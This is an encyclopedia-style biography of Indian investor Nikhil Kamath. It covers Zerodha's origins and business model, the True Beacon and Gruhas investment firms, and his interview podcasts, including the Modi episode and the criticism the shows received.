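# Nikhil Kamath: from stock trading and Zerodha to podcasts on technology and AI

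## Early trading and the founding of Zerodha

Nikhil Kamath (born 1986) is an Indian trader and investor who founded the stockbroker Zerodha with his elder brother Nithin in 2010. He also manages money for very wealthy clients, invests in start-ups and has hosted long recorded interviews since the early 2020s. His guests have included Narendra Modi, India's prime minister; Elon Musk; and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

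Guests of that rank explain much of the attention, and so does Kamath himself. In *WTF Is*, an October 2025 profile by Indulekha Aravind in The News Minute, Nikhil Taneja, who runs a youth-media organisation in Mumbai, said that young men listen to Kamath "in hordes" because he is a self-made billionaire. Aravind added that most of India's rich and famous have family money behind them. She also noticed that Kamath and his interviewers had been telling the same life story for five years: he grew up in a middle-class home, dropped out of school, worked in a call centre, co-founded Zerodha and made billions. The outline is accurate, but some details change from one telling to the next, and Zerodha owes at least as much to his brother as to him.

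That company is a stockbroker, a firm licensed to buy and sell shares on an exchange for its clients. A broker's basic income is brokerage, a fee on each trade, which Indian firms traditionally set as a percentage of the trade's value. Many brokers found clients through sub-brokers, agents who signed people up and kept part of the fees. Brokers also earn interest by lending clients money to buy shares, and they charge small fees for opening and maintaining accounts. How much a broker earns from a client therefore depends mostly on how often the client trades. Someone who buys shares and holds them for ten years pays very little, while someone who trades futures and options (F&O), contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index, may pay several times a day. Nikhil told Fortune India in about 2021 that such contracts made up 70% of all trading in the country.

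### Phones, a call centre and other people's money

The brothers' father managed a branch of Canara Bank, a state-owned lender, and their mother taught music. Nikhil's first business was buying and selling used phones with a friend. He was 14, according to NDTV's *How This School Dropout Became India's Youngest Billionaire*, which draws on an interview he gave in 2021. The business ended when his mother found out, decided he had given up on school, and flushed the phones down the toilet. Open Magazine's *The Intelligent Investor*, from 2024, reports that he sold phones on a Bengaluru street at 15 or 16.

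At 17 he took a job in a call centre, where several of his colleagues were already trading. He worked from 4 pm to 1 am, which left his mornings free for the stock market. He told Open Magazine that he would save Rs 30,000 or Rs 40,000 and put it into futures or options. The account would grow to Rs 100,000 or Rs 200,000, and now and then some event would take it to zero. Such swings are roughly what one would expect from futures and options, because a small deposit controls a much larger position and both gains and losses come fast. When he was about 18, his father gave him some savings to manage, and his boss and co-workers later did the same. The evidence for how well he did for them is his own word and that of his brother Nithin, who has always called him the better trader.

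Nithin, seven years older, had a similar start. He began trading in his late teens, lost about Rs 2 lakh in 2001, some of it borrowed from friends and family, and went to work in a call centre to recover. In 2005 a man he met at a gym looked at his trading record and gave him Rs 25 lakh to invest. Nithin left his job and became a sub-broker for the Reliance group's broking business. The brothers' firm was called Kamath Associates because "It sounded credible", Nithin told Fortune India. Nikhil left his call centre job at 20 and joined him.

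The sub-broking business Kamath Associates was already running when Nikhil arrived in 2006 or 2007, going by the dates Nithin gave in Peak XV's *From the Ground Up*, a talk to start-up founders in September 2022. Profiles of Nikhil, however, tend to say he started it. Zerodha's heads of operations and customer relations both joined the brothers there in those years, and the man who built Zerodha's education site was a client.

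Accounts conflict on when and why Nikhil left school. He has called himself "a 14-year-old school dropout", which would put him in about 9th grade, and UNDP's *The Curious Billionaire* (2025) repeats the age. Republic World (2025) says he finished class 10 first, which would make him about 16, but the same article wrongly credits his success at Zerodha to True Beacon, an asset manager he co-founded in 2019, when Zerodha was already nine years old. South China Morning Post's *Zerodha's Nikhil Kamath on becoming a self-made billionaire* says he left to play chess. In his own fuller account, reported by NDTV, he left when the school did not want him to sit his "boards" and asked to see his parents. Pupils usually take these public examinations at the end of class 10, aged 15 or 16, which is hard to reconcile with his leaving at 14. My best guess is that he started a phone business at 14 and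 left school a year or two later, and that the two ages were confused in later retellings.

 The difference changes nothing in his career, since he was at the call centre by 17 in every version.

Accounts of Kamath's youth often mention chess. In June 2021 he played Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, who was taking on several opponents at once in an online charity event for Covid relief. Kamath won with computer help, and Chess.com banned his account for breaking its fair-play rules. He apologised, calling his conduct "silly" and saying he had meant it for fun and charity, but the grandmaster Pentala Harikrishna and others were not satisfied. Anand said he had "just played the position on the board" and then asked Chess.com to lift the ban. The site restored the account within a day.

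### Why Rs 20 was possible in 2010

The brothers had bet on falling prices before the crash of 2008, and the winnings paid for a broker's licence. Nithin told the venture capital firm Z47 that it was "just enough money", because a new broker has to leave a deposit with the exchange. They registered as a partnership, since partnerships owed a smaller deposit.

Besides a licence, the brothers needed a trading platform, the software that carries orders to the exchange. This was the largest cost for a new broker, and neither of them could write one. Around that time the National Stock Exchange, India's largest, began giving member firms its own platform, NOW, for free to attract new brokers. Nithin said it "almost felt like an arbitrage opportunity", because a newcomer with free technology could compete on price. In Zerodha's *Our 10th anniversary and the future* (2020), he called NOW the only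 reason they could start without a background in technology.

They charged a flat Rs 20 per trade. At a commission of half a percent, a client would pay Rs 500 on a trade worth Rs 1 lakh. If a sub-broker had brought him in on a 60/40 split, the sub-broker would keep Rs 300 and the broker Rs 200. At Zerodha the client paid Rs 20. The gap widened with the size of the trade. For a derivatives trade of Rs 1 crore (10 million), Fortune India compared a fee of Rs 50,000, the same half a percent, with Zerodha's Rs 20. Entrepreneur India's *New Money Multipliers* explains the reasoning: a bigger trade takes the broker no more effort, so it should not cost more.

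Nithin said in the Peak XV talk that before Zerodha, each customer got a different deal depending on his wealth and how hard he bargained, so the largest traders presumably saved less than the half-percent example suggests. He thought open pricing did more than low prices to win the first customers. Zerodha put a calculator online that showed the full cost of any trade, which rivals could not easily copy because they charged every client a different price.

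The fee was too low to pay for advertising. Nithin estimated that winning a customer through marketing would cost Rs 3,000 to Rs 5,000, which would take 150 to 250 trades at Rs 20 each to recover. So he bought a list of active traders and phoned them himself for the first year or more, using a skill he had learned selling to Americans from the call centre. He also often posted on trading forums under pseudonyms, which was somewhat at odds with the transparency the firm promoted. One pseudonym was "Sachin", a helpful customer-service expert whom customers still asked for years later.

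Zerodha's lack of outside investors has become a point of pride, but at first Nithin looked for them and could not find any. He told Z47 that he "did go around" asking for money, at a horrible time to be raising it for a brokerage. Part of the starting capital of about Rs 2 crore came from a friend in Singapore, so "no outside investors" is best understood as no venture capital. By the second or third year the firm was making money, and he no longer saw a use for venture investors' money.

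### What each founder did

The evidence suggests that Nithin introduced the discount model, in which a broker charges a low, usually flat, fee and gives no investment advice, although short biographies often credit Nikhil. Nithin said that he was "probably the first guy to spot the opportunity" in the free software. He never presented the flat fee as an invention, as American discount brokers had been charging one since the early 1990s. He ran the broking business from the first day and told Z47 that he had given up trading to do it, apart from small orders to test the product. Almost all of this comes from Nithin himself, so some caution is warranted. But he readily gives others credit, and Fortune India, after speaking to both brothers, also reported that Nithin managed the business while Nikhil traded.

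The plan in 2010, Nithin wrote on Zerodha's tenth anniversary, was for Nikhil to trade with "the very little money we had left" and earn enough to carry the broking business through its first years. "That's how we survived," he wrote. Nithin had already looked for investors without success, so it is hard to see what else would have paid the bills. The brothers also divided the work partly by temperament. Nithin thought Nikhil's pessimism made him good at trading, and said that getting him to talk to customers was extremely tough. Neither asked about the other's side of the business, and the disagreement Nithin remembered was over a sofa.

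Kailash Nadh, a programmer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, joined Zerodha in 2013 after a start-up that Nithin had been funding failed. He became chief technology officer and built the software that Zerodha's later growth depended on. Nithin says Nadh is as much a co-founder as he is, though Nadh doesn't like the title. Zerodha's website lists Nithin as founder and chief executive and Nikhil as co-founder and chief financial officer. By about 2021 Nikhil was spending more of his time on True Beacon. He still owned just under 30% of Zerodha in 2024, according to Open Magazine, and most of his fortune comes from that stake.

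### From day traders to a mass market

Growth was slow at first. Any member firm could use the free exchange software, and one competitor copied whatever Zerodha published. The market was also small. Nithin estimated that no more than 300,000 to 400,000 Indians actively speculated, and people who wanted to invest rather than speculate went to the big banks' brokers.

Kite, the platform that Nadh's team released in 2015, solved both problems. It was simple enough for a first-time investor and still had what a day trader needed. According to Entrepreneur, Zerodha stopped charging for ordinary share investing the same year. It had charged its Rs 20 fee on those trades for its first five years, although later profiles often treat free trades as the founding idea. The free trades brought in people who might never pay much, while F&O and same-day traders supplied the income.

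In 2016 brokers became able to open accounts online using Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, and a 40-page form became a 15-minute process. Nithin regards this as the tipping point. Any broker could take advantage of this change and of the cheap mobile internet that spread the same year, but Zerodha had a product ready.

The pandemic helped Zerodha grow from 2 million customers in February 2020 to about 11 million by September 2022, with the same staff of 1,050. In November 2020 customers complained that they could not get into Kite, and the company acknowledged a technical problem, although Nithin told the Peak XV audience that there had been no downtime over the whole period. He credited much of the growth to luck and to a market that had been rising for most of the company's life.

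### The position in 2026

The market stopped rising in September 2024. *Zerodha's FY26 revenue, profit stay flat at Rs 8,500 crore* (IANS, 2026) reports revenue of about Rs 8,500 crore and profit of about Rs 4,300 crore for the year to March 2026, both roughly level with the year before. The figures are approximate because the company publishes a bar chart without exact amounts. *Zerodha brokerage revenue drops 40% in Q1 FY26* (Manchanada) gives revenue of Rs 8,370 crore and profit of over Rs 4,700 crore for the year to March 2024. On these numbers, profit has slipped over two years while revenue has barely moved, though profit is still about half of revenue, a very high margin.

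Regulation caused part of the damage. From October 2024 the authorities tightened the rules on futures and options, where most small traders lose money. They cut the number of weekly options contracts, and the government raised the tax on options trades. Brokers also lost a rebate on the fees that exchanges charge them. In the quarter to June 2025, Zerodha's brokerage income was nearly 40% lower than a year earlier. Inc42's *Zerodha Mulls Ending Zero-Brokerage Model After 40% Decline In Q1 FY26 Revenue* reported Nithin's warning that he might have to start charging for share investing.

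So far he has not. Zerodha's price list still shows no brokerage on shares that a client buys and keeps. Options cost Rs 20 an order. Futures and same-day share trades cost 0.03% of the order or Rs 20, whichever is lower, so the cap applies to orders above about Rs 66,700. Zerodha's *Clarification on additional brokerage for F&O trades* (2026) describes one exception, an extra Rs 20 per order for traders who pledge shares as security and fall more than Rs 5 lakh short of the cash they should hold. This charge affects fewer than 10,000 people.

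Zerodha made up the missing income with margin funding, which means lending customers money to buy shares. In 2022 Nithin was refusing to offer it. He thought it could add $100 million or more a year in cash, but that it was a terrible product for the customer. Zerodha began offering it in December 2024. In the anniversary letter that Zerodha (2026) posted in August, he put it at about 10% of revenue, said that it was still wrong for most customers, and admitted that its growth was scaring him. Of the main business, he wrote, "F&O trading is bad for almost 99% of retail traders." He expects the rules to keep tightening, and he compared his position to that of ITC, the Indian tobacco company that moved into hotels.

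Whether Zerodha or Groww is larger depends on the measure. Business Today's *Zerodha @17.5 million clients, Groww @16.9 million* (2026) compares Zerodha's clients with Groww's active users. Groww, a younger firm that raised venture capital, had overtaken Zerodha in active customers by 2024, and IANS reported that it was growing faster, from a smaller financial base. Nithin concedes that Zerodha's share of active customers has fallen, but he prefers to count the value of the shares and funds that clients hold. He estimates that Zerodha is now the largest broker in India by that measure. The measure is convenient for Zerodha but defensible, since people move their savings less readily than they open a second account.

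Zerodha's size now helps protect it from new competitors. Nithin wrote that the company needs something like Rs 11,000 crore of capital to run at its present scale, and a newcomer would need the same. The brothers entered the business when the deposit was small and the software was free.

Zerodha is also moving into business that does not depend on how often small traders trade. In 2026 a subsidiary, Zerodha Corporate Advisors, obtained a merchant-banking licence, which lets it do investment-banking work such as managing companies' share offerings. Trading in existing shares has slowed, but new companies are still listing on the Indian market almost daily.

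## True Beacon and Gruhas: managing and investing money

By 2019 Nikhil Kamath and Richard Pattle, a British private banker, had started True Beacon, an asset manager (a firm that invests clients' money for a fee). It served very rich Indian families and, later, foreigners investing in India, so it did not depend on small traders. Some biographies give the founding year as 2020, but the first fund's published returns begin in September 2019. Entrepreneur lists both Kamath brothers as founders, while the firm lists only Nikhil and Pattle.

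According to a True Beacon press release (2021), Pattle spent 18 years as a military helicopter pilot, ran the household of the then Prince of Wales, and worked for five years at Standard Chartered's private bank, where he covered 250 very wealthy families. He became True Beacon's chief executive, and Kamath became its chief investment officer.

In *From dropout to fintech disruptor*, an Al Jazeera interview from September 2021, Kamath told Bahree that Zerodha's typical customer was about 30 and had $1,000 in his account, while True Beacon's typical client was "essentially" a billionaire. An asset manager's income grows with the money it manages, so he preferred to go where most of the money was. The legal minimum for a fund of this type was Rs 1 crore, but True Beacon usually looked for clients with at least Rs 15 crore.

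That last figure comes from *Our new venture beat Nifty by 25% against 8% aimed* (Kumar, 2020), an interview in which Kamath also explained how the first fund, True Beacon One, invested. About 65% of the money went into 18 to 22 companies from the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The other 35% went into derivatives trades that followed mathematical rules. His example was a pair of similar software companies, Infosys and TCS. Suppose that for every point the index rises, Infosys usually rises by 1 and TCS by 1.2. If TCS begins to rise by 1.4, the fund sells TCS and buys Infosys. It profits if the old relationship returns, whichever way the market moves, and loses if the relationship has changed permanently. This part of the fund tended to bet on falling prices, to offset some of the losses on the shares in a bad year.

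Kamath hoped to beat the Nifty by 6 to 8 percentage points a year. In its first full year the fund returned 29.7%, 26.6 points more than the Nifty, according to Lokmat Times' *Asset management firm True Beacon's flagship fund records 26.6% outperformance* (2020). That year included the pandemic crash, which probably helped a fund with a third of its money in such trades. Kamath said it was still early days.

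### A fee on profits

He stressed the fees at least as much. He told Kumar that someone who invested Rs 100 in a typical fund for the rich lost Rs 1 or 2 to a distributor, paid set-up and exit charges, and then paid the manager Rs 2 every year whether or not the fund made money. True Beacon dealt with clients directly and charged only 10% of profits. Most such funds reported their value once a month, through a relationship manager or a spreadsheet. True Beacon's clients could check the value daily on a dashboard and withdraw money by clicking a button.

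On an investment of Rs 10 crore, the two ways of charging compare like this:

| Gain in the year | 2% annual charge | 10% of profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rs 20 lakh | Nothing |
| 12% | Rs 20 lakh | Rs 12 lakh |
| 20% | Rs 20 lakh | Rs 20 lakh |
| 30% | Rs 20 lakh | Rs 30 lakh |

The profit share costs clients more than a 2% charge when the fund gains over 20%, and it saves them a lot mainly in poor years. The fund's first year was close to the bottom row, so its early clients probably paid about 50% more than they would have under the 2% charge, though they still made a large gain. Kamath's stated goal was a return of 16% to 18% in a year when the Nifty returned 10%. At that return, a client would have saved only Rs 2 lakh to Rs 4 lakh.

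The fund also applied a "high watermark", according to BW Disrupt, charging fees only on gains above the investment's previous highest value. If Rs 10 crore grew to Rs 12 crore, fell to Rs 11 crore and then recovered to Rs 12.5 crore, the client would pay fees on Rs 2 crore in the first year, on nothing in the second and on Rs 50 lakh in the third.

Kamath called the arrangement "very client aligned", because if clients made nothing for three years, neither would the firm. That is true, but a manager who shares in the gains and not in the losses has some reason to take risks with clients' money. The 10% fee also applied to all profits, including those a client could have earned from a cheap fund tracking the Nifty.

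His other argument was about compounding. He told Bahree that over 20 years, a 2% charge is "like 50 percent of your principal". If the manager takes 2% of the balance at the end of each year, 98% is left, and 0.98 to the power of 20 is about 0.67. The charge therefore reduces the client's final balance by about a third, whatever the returns.

Total fees, as a share of the original principal, depend on how fast the money grows. With no growth, 20 years of 2% annual fees add up to a third of the principal. With 4% annual growth they add up to half, as Kamath said, and with 12% to about 125%. At 12%, Rs 10 crore would grow to about Rs 96 crore without fees, Rs 64 crore after a 2% annual fee and Rs 78 crore after a 10% profit share. Kamath's estimate was rough, and it was too low for the returns he was aiming for.

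### The network of "aggregated influence"

Kamath also wanted to introduce True Beacon's clients to one another so that they could do business. He told Bahree that the clients included one of India's largest cement companies and one of the country's top bankers, and that deals between them would close faster because each could speak directly to the person in charge. He called this a "platform of aggregated influence" and compared it to an old-school merchant bank. He said that the platform would be closed, that he would have to charge for it at some point, and that some version should be ready by the end of the financial year, in March 2022. The plan would have made True Beacon a middleman, although the firm advertised that it had none.

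The platform does not seem to have launched. In December 2022 the firm still described itself as "connecting over 500 clients across geographies and industries", according to The NFA Post. Outlook India's *Abhijeet Pai Joins Nikhil Kamath And Richard Pattle* (2022) reported that Pai, a Hyderabad industrialist, joined that month as a general partner to find and carry out private deals for clients. In its profile in PMS Bazaar's *True Beacon Investment Advisors LLP*, the firm still offers "global deal flow" and "venture building opportunities". Most likely the plan was scaled back to making introductions, as private banks have long done.

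### What True Beacon sells now

True Beacon's foreign business began in May 2021 with True Beacon Global, a copy of its first fund. The new fund was set up in GIFT City, a special economic zone in Gujarat that does not tax gains on derivatives. Arabian Business also reported plans for a fund aimed at Middle Eastern investors that would raise $100 million in its first year.

In 2022, True Beacon added portfolio management services, in which each client has a separate account instead of a share in a common fund. The average fee would be under 1%, compared with the 2% to 3% that rivals typically charged, according to Business Today's *Zerodha's Nikhil Kamath-backed True Beacon looks at disrupting UHNI wealth management arena* (2022).

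The fees on at least one of these products are now much higher. Business Today's *True Beacon*, a data page from August 2026, lists the fees for EqFactorQuant, a strategy that chooses shares partly by statistical methods. Clients pay either a fixed 2.5% a year, or 1.5% plus 5% of profits once the return passes 10%. Anyone who leaves within a year pays another 1%. On Rs 10 crore and a 12% gain, a client would pay Rs 25 lakh on the fixed plan or about Rs 21 lakh on the mixed one, compared with Rs 12 lakh under the founding model. With no gain, the client would pay Rs 25 lakh or Rs 15 lakh, compared with nothing under the founding model.

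Kamath set out to abolish these charges. The original fund may still take only a share of profits, but the firm no longer applies that rule to everything it offers. EqFactorQuant lost about 4% in the year to November 2025, and at the current rates its clients would have paid fees for that year despite the loss.

The strategy also manages much less money than it did. The *IA Insight Report* from APMI, the portfolio managers' trade association, put its assets at Rs 421.87 crore in about mid-2025. By August 2026 they had fallen to Rs 133.19 crore. Investment losses of a few per cent cannot explain a fall of two-thirds, so clients must have moved their money out. Much of it may have stayed with the firm, whose total assets fell only from Rs 764.78 crore in November 2025 to Rs 732.95 crore in August 2026. True Beacon also runs a strategy that buys companies of all sizes, which holds Rs 149 crore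 and is ranked 222nd of 286 in its category by Business Today. Its other products are accounts tailored to individual clients, which APMI put at Rs 85 crore in January 2026, and a small strategy that it started in June 2025.

True Beacon has grown since June 2020, when it managed just over Rs 300 crore, but it is still much smaller than Zerodha. Kamath said then that his methods would work with up to Rs 15,000 crore. The current total is about 5% of that, although it may leave out the original fund. PMS Bazaar counted 394 clients in November 2025, which makes the average holding a little under Rs 2 crore. Some clients may be billionaires testing the firm with small sums, but the average is far below the Rs 15 crore that Kamath used to look for.

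He no longer appears to choose the investments himself. PMS Bazaar names the fund managers as Sankaranarayanan Krishnan and Saurabh Dhole.

### Gruhas

Pai was already Kamath's partner in another firm when he joined True Beacon. The two had founded Gruhas Proptech in 2021 to back start-ups that bring new technology to construction and property, according to MediaNews4U. Pai was the more natural fit of the two for this work, as president of the machinery maker Puzzolana and an investor in private companies. The firm later shortened its name to Gruhas and widened its interests. On its website, Gruhas claims more than 50 investments and lists its areas as climate technology, buildings and infrastructure, artificial intelligence, and media and consumer goods.

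Most of the companies it features are connected to property, energy or services. Strata lets people invest in real estate, Ossus Biorenewables makes hydrogen from wastewater, Matel builds electric powertrains, and Emoha looks after elderly people at home.

Besides making its own investments, Gruhas runs two funds with partners. The first is the Gruhas Collective Consumer Fund, run with Collective Artists Network, a Mumbai agency that manages Deepika Padukone, Ranveer Singh and other film stars. Entrackr reported that the fund planned to invest about Rs 150 crore in 10 to 15 consumer start-ups, and that Kamath and the agency's founder, Vijay Subramaniam, would run it as general partners. According to the Free Press Journal, the two firms would contribute equal amounts and raise the rest from outside, and the average deal would be about Rs 8 crore. Besides money, the agency can presumably offer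 a new snack or clothing brand access to its film stars and influencers.

By October 2025 the fund had raised Rs 100 crore of its original Rs 150 crore target, with an option to raise the other Rs 50 crore. Entrepreneur India's *Gruhas Collective Consumer Fund Closes Maiden Fund at INR 100 Cr* reported that it had backed seven companies, including the food brand Superyou and Bold Care, and projected a return of 70% a year. That projection deserves little weight. At that rate, money would grow about 14-fold in five years, and the estimate relied on higher valuations for two of the seven companies, gains that become cash only when somebody buys the shares.

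The second fund returns to property, Gruhas's original focus. In 2025, Gruhas and the property developer Brigade launched the Rs 300 crore Earth Fund for property technology and sustainability. It is roughly a quarter of the size of the $150 million property fund Gruhas announced in 2021. According to F4 Fund's *Earth Fund Research*, a managing partner leads a separate investment team, and Kamath, Pai and other senior figures from the sponsors and outside firms advise it.

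### Whose money, and how much of it in AI

A headline that Kamath has "backed" a start-up can refer to money from Gruhas, Rainmatter or his personal fortune. Gruhas invests for Kamath, Pai and, in its funds, outside investors. Rainmatter is Zerodha's fund for financial technology, health, climate and deep tech. Zerodha's *Rainmatter’s climate and deep tech investments* (2026) explains that the fund uses only the broker's own capital and so has no outside investors to answer to. Kamath has an indirect interest in Rainmatter through his stake in Zerodha. That stake also accounts for most of his personal fortune. The three sometimes overlap. Gruhas and Rainmatter, for example, both invested in Ossus and SolarSquare, a solar company.

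His personal investments include the electric scooter maker Ather, the gaming company Nazara, and Subko, a coffee brand whose $10 million funding round he led. He told Open Magazine that Ather's marketing and sales were weak but that its product was "like the iPhone" of Indian electric vehicles, and that the rest can be fixed if the product is good. By 2024 he considered himself "very little a trader and mostly an investor", partly because of his age and partly because of tax. He put the tax on trading profits at 40% and on investment gains at 10%, so a 50% trading profit left him with about as much after tax as a 33% gain on an investment. He also said his podcast topics often match sectors he wants to invest in.

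As far as the record shows, AI is a small part of these investments. Gruhas calls AI a "compelling investment opportunity worth the risk" on its website, but none of the companies featured there is mainly an AI business. Pipeseed, a database of start-up deals, lists Gruhas among the investors in 1Buy.AI, a Delhi company that uses AI to help manufacturers buy electronic parts. The company raised about $3.5 million in January 2026, but how much came from Gruhas is unknown. No AI company stands out among Kamath's personal investments.

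He has since become openly wary of the sector's finances. In October 2026 he estimated that investors were putting about $1 trillion a year into AI while it earned between $100 billion and $200 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Raise capital now’* (2026). He advised start-ups to raise money while they could, because 2027 might be hard. His record on timing is mixed. In September 2021 he called the Indian stock market "very evidently a bubble" and thought it was near its top. The Nifty peaked the next month and had fallen by more than 15% by June 2022, but then recovered and reached new highs until September 2024.

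## The two podcasts: format, guests and criticism

Kamath began podcasting in March 2023, though some biographies put the launch a year later. His show "WTF is" had already reached its 16th episode by March 2024. Play Podcasts, a directory that reproduces the show's notes, dates the first episode, "WTF is Metaverse?", to 14 March 2023. Business Today's *Microsoft vs Meta* (2023) covered it the following week as a new podcast called "Unedited with Nikhil Kamath". By the second episode, in April, Kamath had renamed the show "WTF is".

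The metaverse was a network of virtual worlds that Meta and other companies were then promoting as the future of the internet. Kamath's panel included the comedian Tanmay Bhat; Umang Bedi, a former head of Meta in India; and Aprameya Radhakrishna, who ran the social network Koo. Kamath asked, as a trader might, for one listed company to bet on. The founder of a metaverse start-up chose Microsoft, and Radhakrishna argued that Meta's only successes since Facebook were acquisitions. Kamath has since asked most of his business panels some version of the same question.

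Kamath told UNDP that many of his ventures respond to "a genuine need I identify". His first example was "a need for better content", which suggests why he started the show. He also named content, along with AI and energy, as the next big thing in Indian start-ups. Since his topics often match sectors he wants to invest in, the show probably began as both a public service and market research.

### How "WTF is" explains an industry

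In a typical episode of *WTF is with Nikhil Kamath*, three or four founders sit around a table for two to four hours while Kamath asks how their industry makes money and where a newcomer could get in. The intended audience is young people who have not yet started a company. On the show, Kamath called an April 2025 episode on consumer electronics "a playbook for any curious 20-something in India". In a skincare episode that November, he asked three founders what an imaginary 25-year-old called Dilip should build next.

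The restaurant episode of October 2023 illustrates Kamath's method. His guests were Riyaaz Amlani, who founded the café chain Social; Zorawar Kalra, who founded Farzi Cafe; and Pooja Dhingra, who runs the Le15 patisserie. The episode runs nearly three and a half hours, and the timestamps in TuneIn's *WTF is with Nikhil Kamath* show that most of the first hour was about the guests' lives, including Dhingra's decision to leave law school and Amlani's days as a DJ. The panel then discussed why most restaurants fail, how cheap credit and delivery-only kitchens had changed the trade, and what owners can learn from sales data.

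After an hour and 40 minutes, Kamath brought out a checklist for starting a food business, which took 20 minutes. The panel spent about as long on supplies and location, and somewhat less on the delivery apps. Design, staffing and seasonal demand came next, and the episode ended with a blind tasting to test the experts. The notes included an invitation for anyone under 22 building a food business to apply for support.

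This is far more practical detail than most business interviews offer. The weakness is the choice of guests. According to the episode's trailer, roughly 60% of restaurants close in their first year, yet all three panellists had built well-known brands. People who succeeded can explain what they did, but they can't easily tell which choices mattered, because owners who failed may have made many of the same ones. Dilip would probably have learned more if the panel had included a restaurateur who had gone bankrupt.

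Kamath is also an investor in several of the businesses he features. The electric-vehicle episode of December 2023 included the heads of Ossus and the scooter maker Ather. Nazara's chief executive joined the gaming panel, and a co-founder of Subko joined the one on craft drinks. Other guests later became business partners. Vijay Subramaniam of Collective Artists Network appeared five months before he and Kamath announced their consumer fund, and Nirupa Shankar of Brigade appeared five months before Brigade and Gruhas launched the Earth Fund.

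Founders an investor has backed may be good guests, but viewers should know about the connection, especially when the discussion turns to competitors. Kamath's notes to the electric-vehicle episode list a segment headed "Ola Vs Ather : Which is better?". The panel included Ather's chief executive but nobody from Ola. The notes describe Kamath as a co-founder of Gruhas but don't mention his interests in Ather or Ossus, though he may have mentioned these during the recording.

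### One guest at a time

The second show, "People by WTF", began on 16 June 2024 with a half-hour interview of Bill Gates. Its notes, reproduced in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast People by WTF*, describe it as "one-on-one conversations with personalities who stand out in various industries". Kamath had already tried this format once, in July 2023, when he talked for two hours with Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, the founder of the drug company Biocon, in what was nominally an episode of "WTF is". The most likely reason for a separate show is that someone like Gates will not sit on a panel for three hours, and that viewers want to hear about his life as well as his industry.

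On "WTF is", Kamath interviews founders for information about a trade, while on "People by WTF" he asks guests about childhood, money, insecurity and belief, and often brings in his own views. The length depends on the guest. Gates spoke with him for 31 minutes, while Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and his wife Akshata Murty stayed for three hours in March 2026.

Kamath's first guests were mostly people he knew. Mazumdar-Shaw was a neighbour, his brother Nithin joined panels on health and venture capital, and Bhat appeared three times in the first eight months. Early guests also included the actor Suniel Shetty, who was on the health panel in July 2023, and the film stars Tara Sutaria and Bhumi Pednekar, who followed within eight months.

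After Gates, the guests became much more prominent. In the second half of 2024 Kamath interviewed the film star Ranbir Kapoor; Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led the creation of India's digital identity system; and Kumar Birla, who chairs one of the country's largest business groups. Modi appeared in January 2025, followed that year by the prime minister of New Zealand, the heads of YouTube, Netflix and Uber, and several leaders of AI companies. In 2026 Kamath has interviewed the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank.

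Each famous guest presumably made the next one easier to get, but Kamath also had help. In his notes to two episodes, he thanked Manoj Ladwa, a friend who runs the India Global Forum, a series of conferences for politicians and business leaders. The episodes were the interview with Elon Musk and a conversation with a minister from the United Arab Emirates that he recorded at the forum in Dubai. Kamath met Harari at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

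### The Modi interview

Kamath released his interview with Modi, Modi's first podcast appearance, on 10 January 2025. It lasts two hours and six minutes. Going by the headings in MyPodcastData's list, about 12 minutes cover Modi's childhood and student life, and the longest part, at 73 minutes, compares politics with entrepreneurship. That part deals with competition, ideology, anxiety, setbacks, risk, money, and the "moti chamdi", or thick skin, that a politician needs on social media.

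Only about 25 of the 126 minutes come under headings on policymaking, governance or India's place in the world. That balance suited an audience of would-be founders, and Kamath wanted to know how a young person should think about entering politics. He asked New Zealand's Christopher Luxon similar questions three months later. But the balance also let India's prime minister spend most of a long interview on his character and outlook, and much less on what his government had done.

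Modi's most widely reported remark was that he was human and not God, which the Indian Express used in its headline. It drew attention because he had said during the 2024 election campaign that he was convinced God had sent him. The opposition Congress party dismissed the new remark as damage control. The interview also changed how people described Kamath. Later profiles introduce him as the podcaster who interviewed Modi, usually before they mention True Beacon or Gruhas.

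### The audience and the "self-made" story

View counts for Kamath's videos vary widely. Invidious, a service that mirrors YouTube pages, lists them for 15 of his recent videos as of about February 2025. The most popular had 4.4 million views after roughly a month, three others had passed 1 million, and the median was 226,000. Some of the low counts probably belong to trailers, which Kamath posts as separate videos. In October 2025 The News Minute put his viewers in the lakhs (hundreds of thousands) and credited him with millions of views. These two figures are compatible because one viewer can account for many views, but neither measures how many people finish a three-hour episode.

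Indulekha Aravind's profile, published that month in both The News Minute and Newslaundry, better explains Kamath's appeal to his audience. Yash Gawde, a 22-year-old start-up founder in Mumbai, told her that Kamath's story "feels relatable" because he came from a normal middle-class family. Gawde and his friends, whom he described as nerds and business owners, regard Kamath as their hero. Mazumdar-Shaw was one of India's best-known businesswomen long before she went on the show, but she said that after it younger people began asking her for selfies, and airport staff told her they had seen the episode.

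Aravind accepted that Kamath made his own fortune, but she had doubts about how he tells the story and what he does with the attention. He has called his family "typical, middle-class, Brahmin", and she observed that he mentions his caste, traditionally the highest-ranking in Hinduism, without seeming conscious of the privilege that comes with it. His father had a secure bank job, and Kamath has said that his cousins all have advanced degrees. A young man with less education and fewer connections around him would take a bigger risk by leaving school as Kamath did. Still, these advantages don't amount to inherited wealth, and many people who had them never built a Zerodha.

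Aravind also pointed out that Kamath had been overshadowed by his brother a decade earlier, but by 2025 had a wider and more powerful network than the most successful of his peers. She wrote that he was using it to share his worldview, even on subjects that might be outside his expertise. She opened her piece with a 2021 podcast in which Kamath told his interviewer to "pick the faults in my life" and not to worry about offending him.

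### The alcohol episode

A July 2024 episode of "WTF is" on India's alcohol business is the clearest example of a subject outside Kamath's expertise. The panelists were Abhishek Khaitan, who runs the large distiller Radico Khaitan; Minakshi Singh, a co-founder of the Delhi bar Sidecar; Shuchir Suri, who started a gin festival; and Suraj Shenai, the founder of a Goan brewery. They discussed how to build an international brand, open a bar and deal with taxes that differ from state to state.

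Within days Cyriac Abby Philips, a liver specialist with a large online following as "The Liver Doc", accused Kamath of glorifying the business and spreading medically debunked ideas about drinking. "No level of alcohol consumption is safe for human health," he wrote. The World Health Organization had taken the same position in January 2023.

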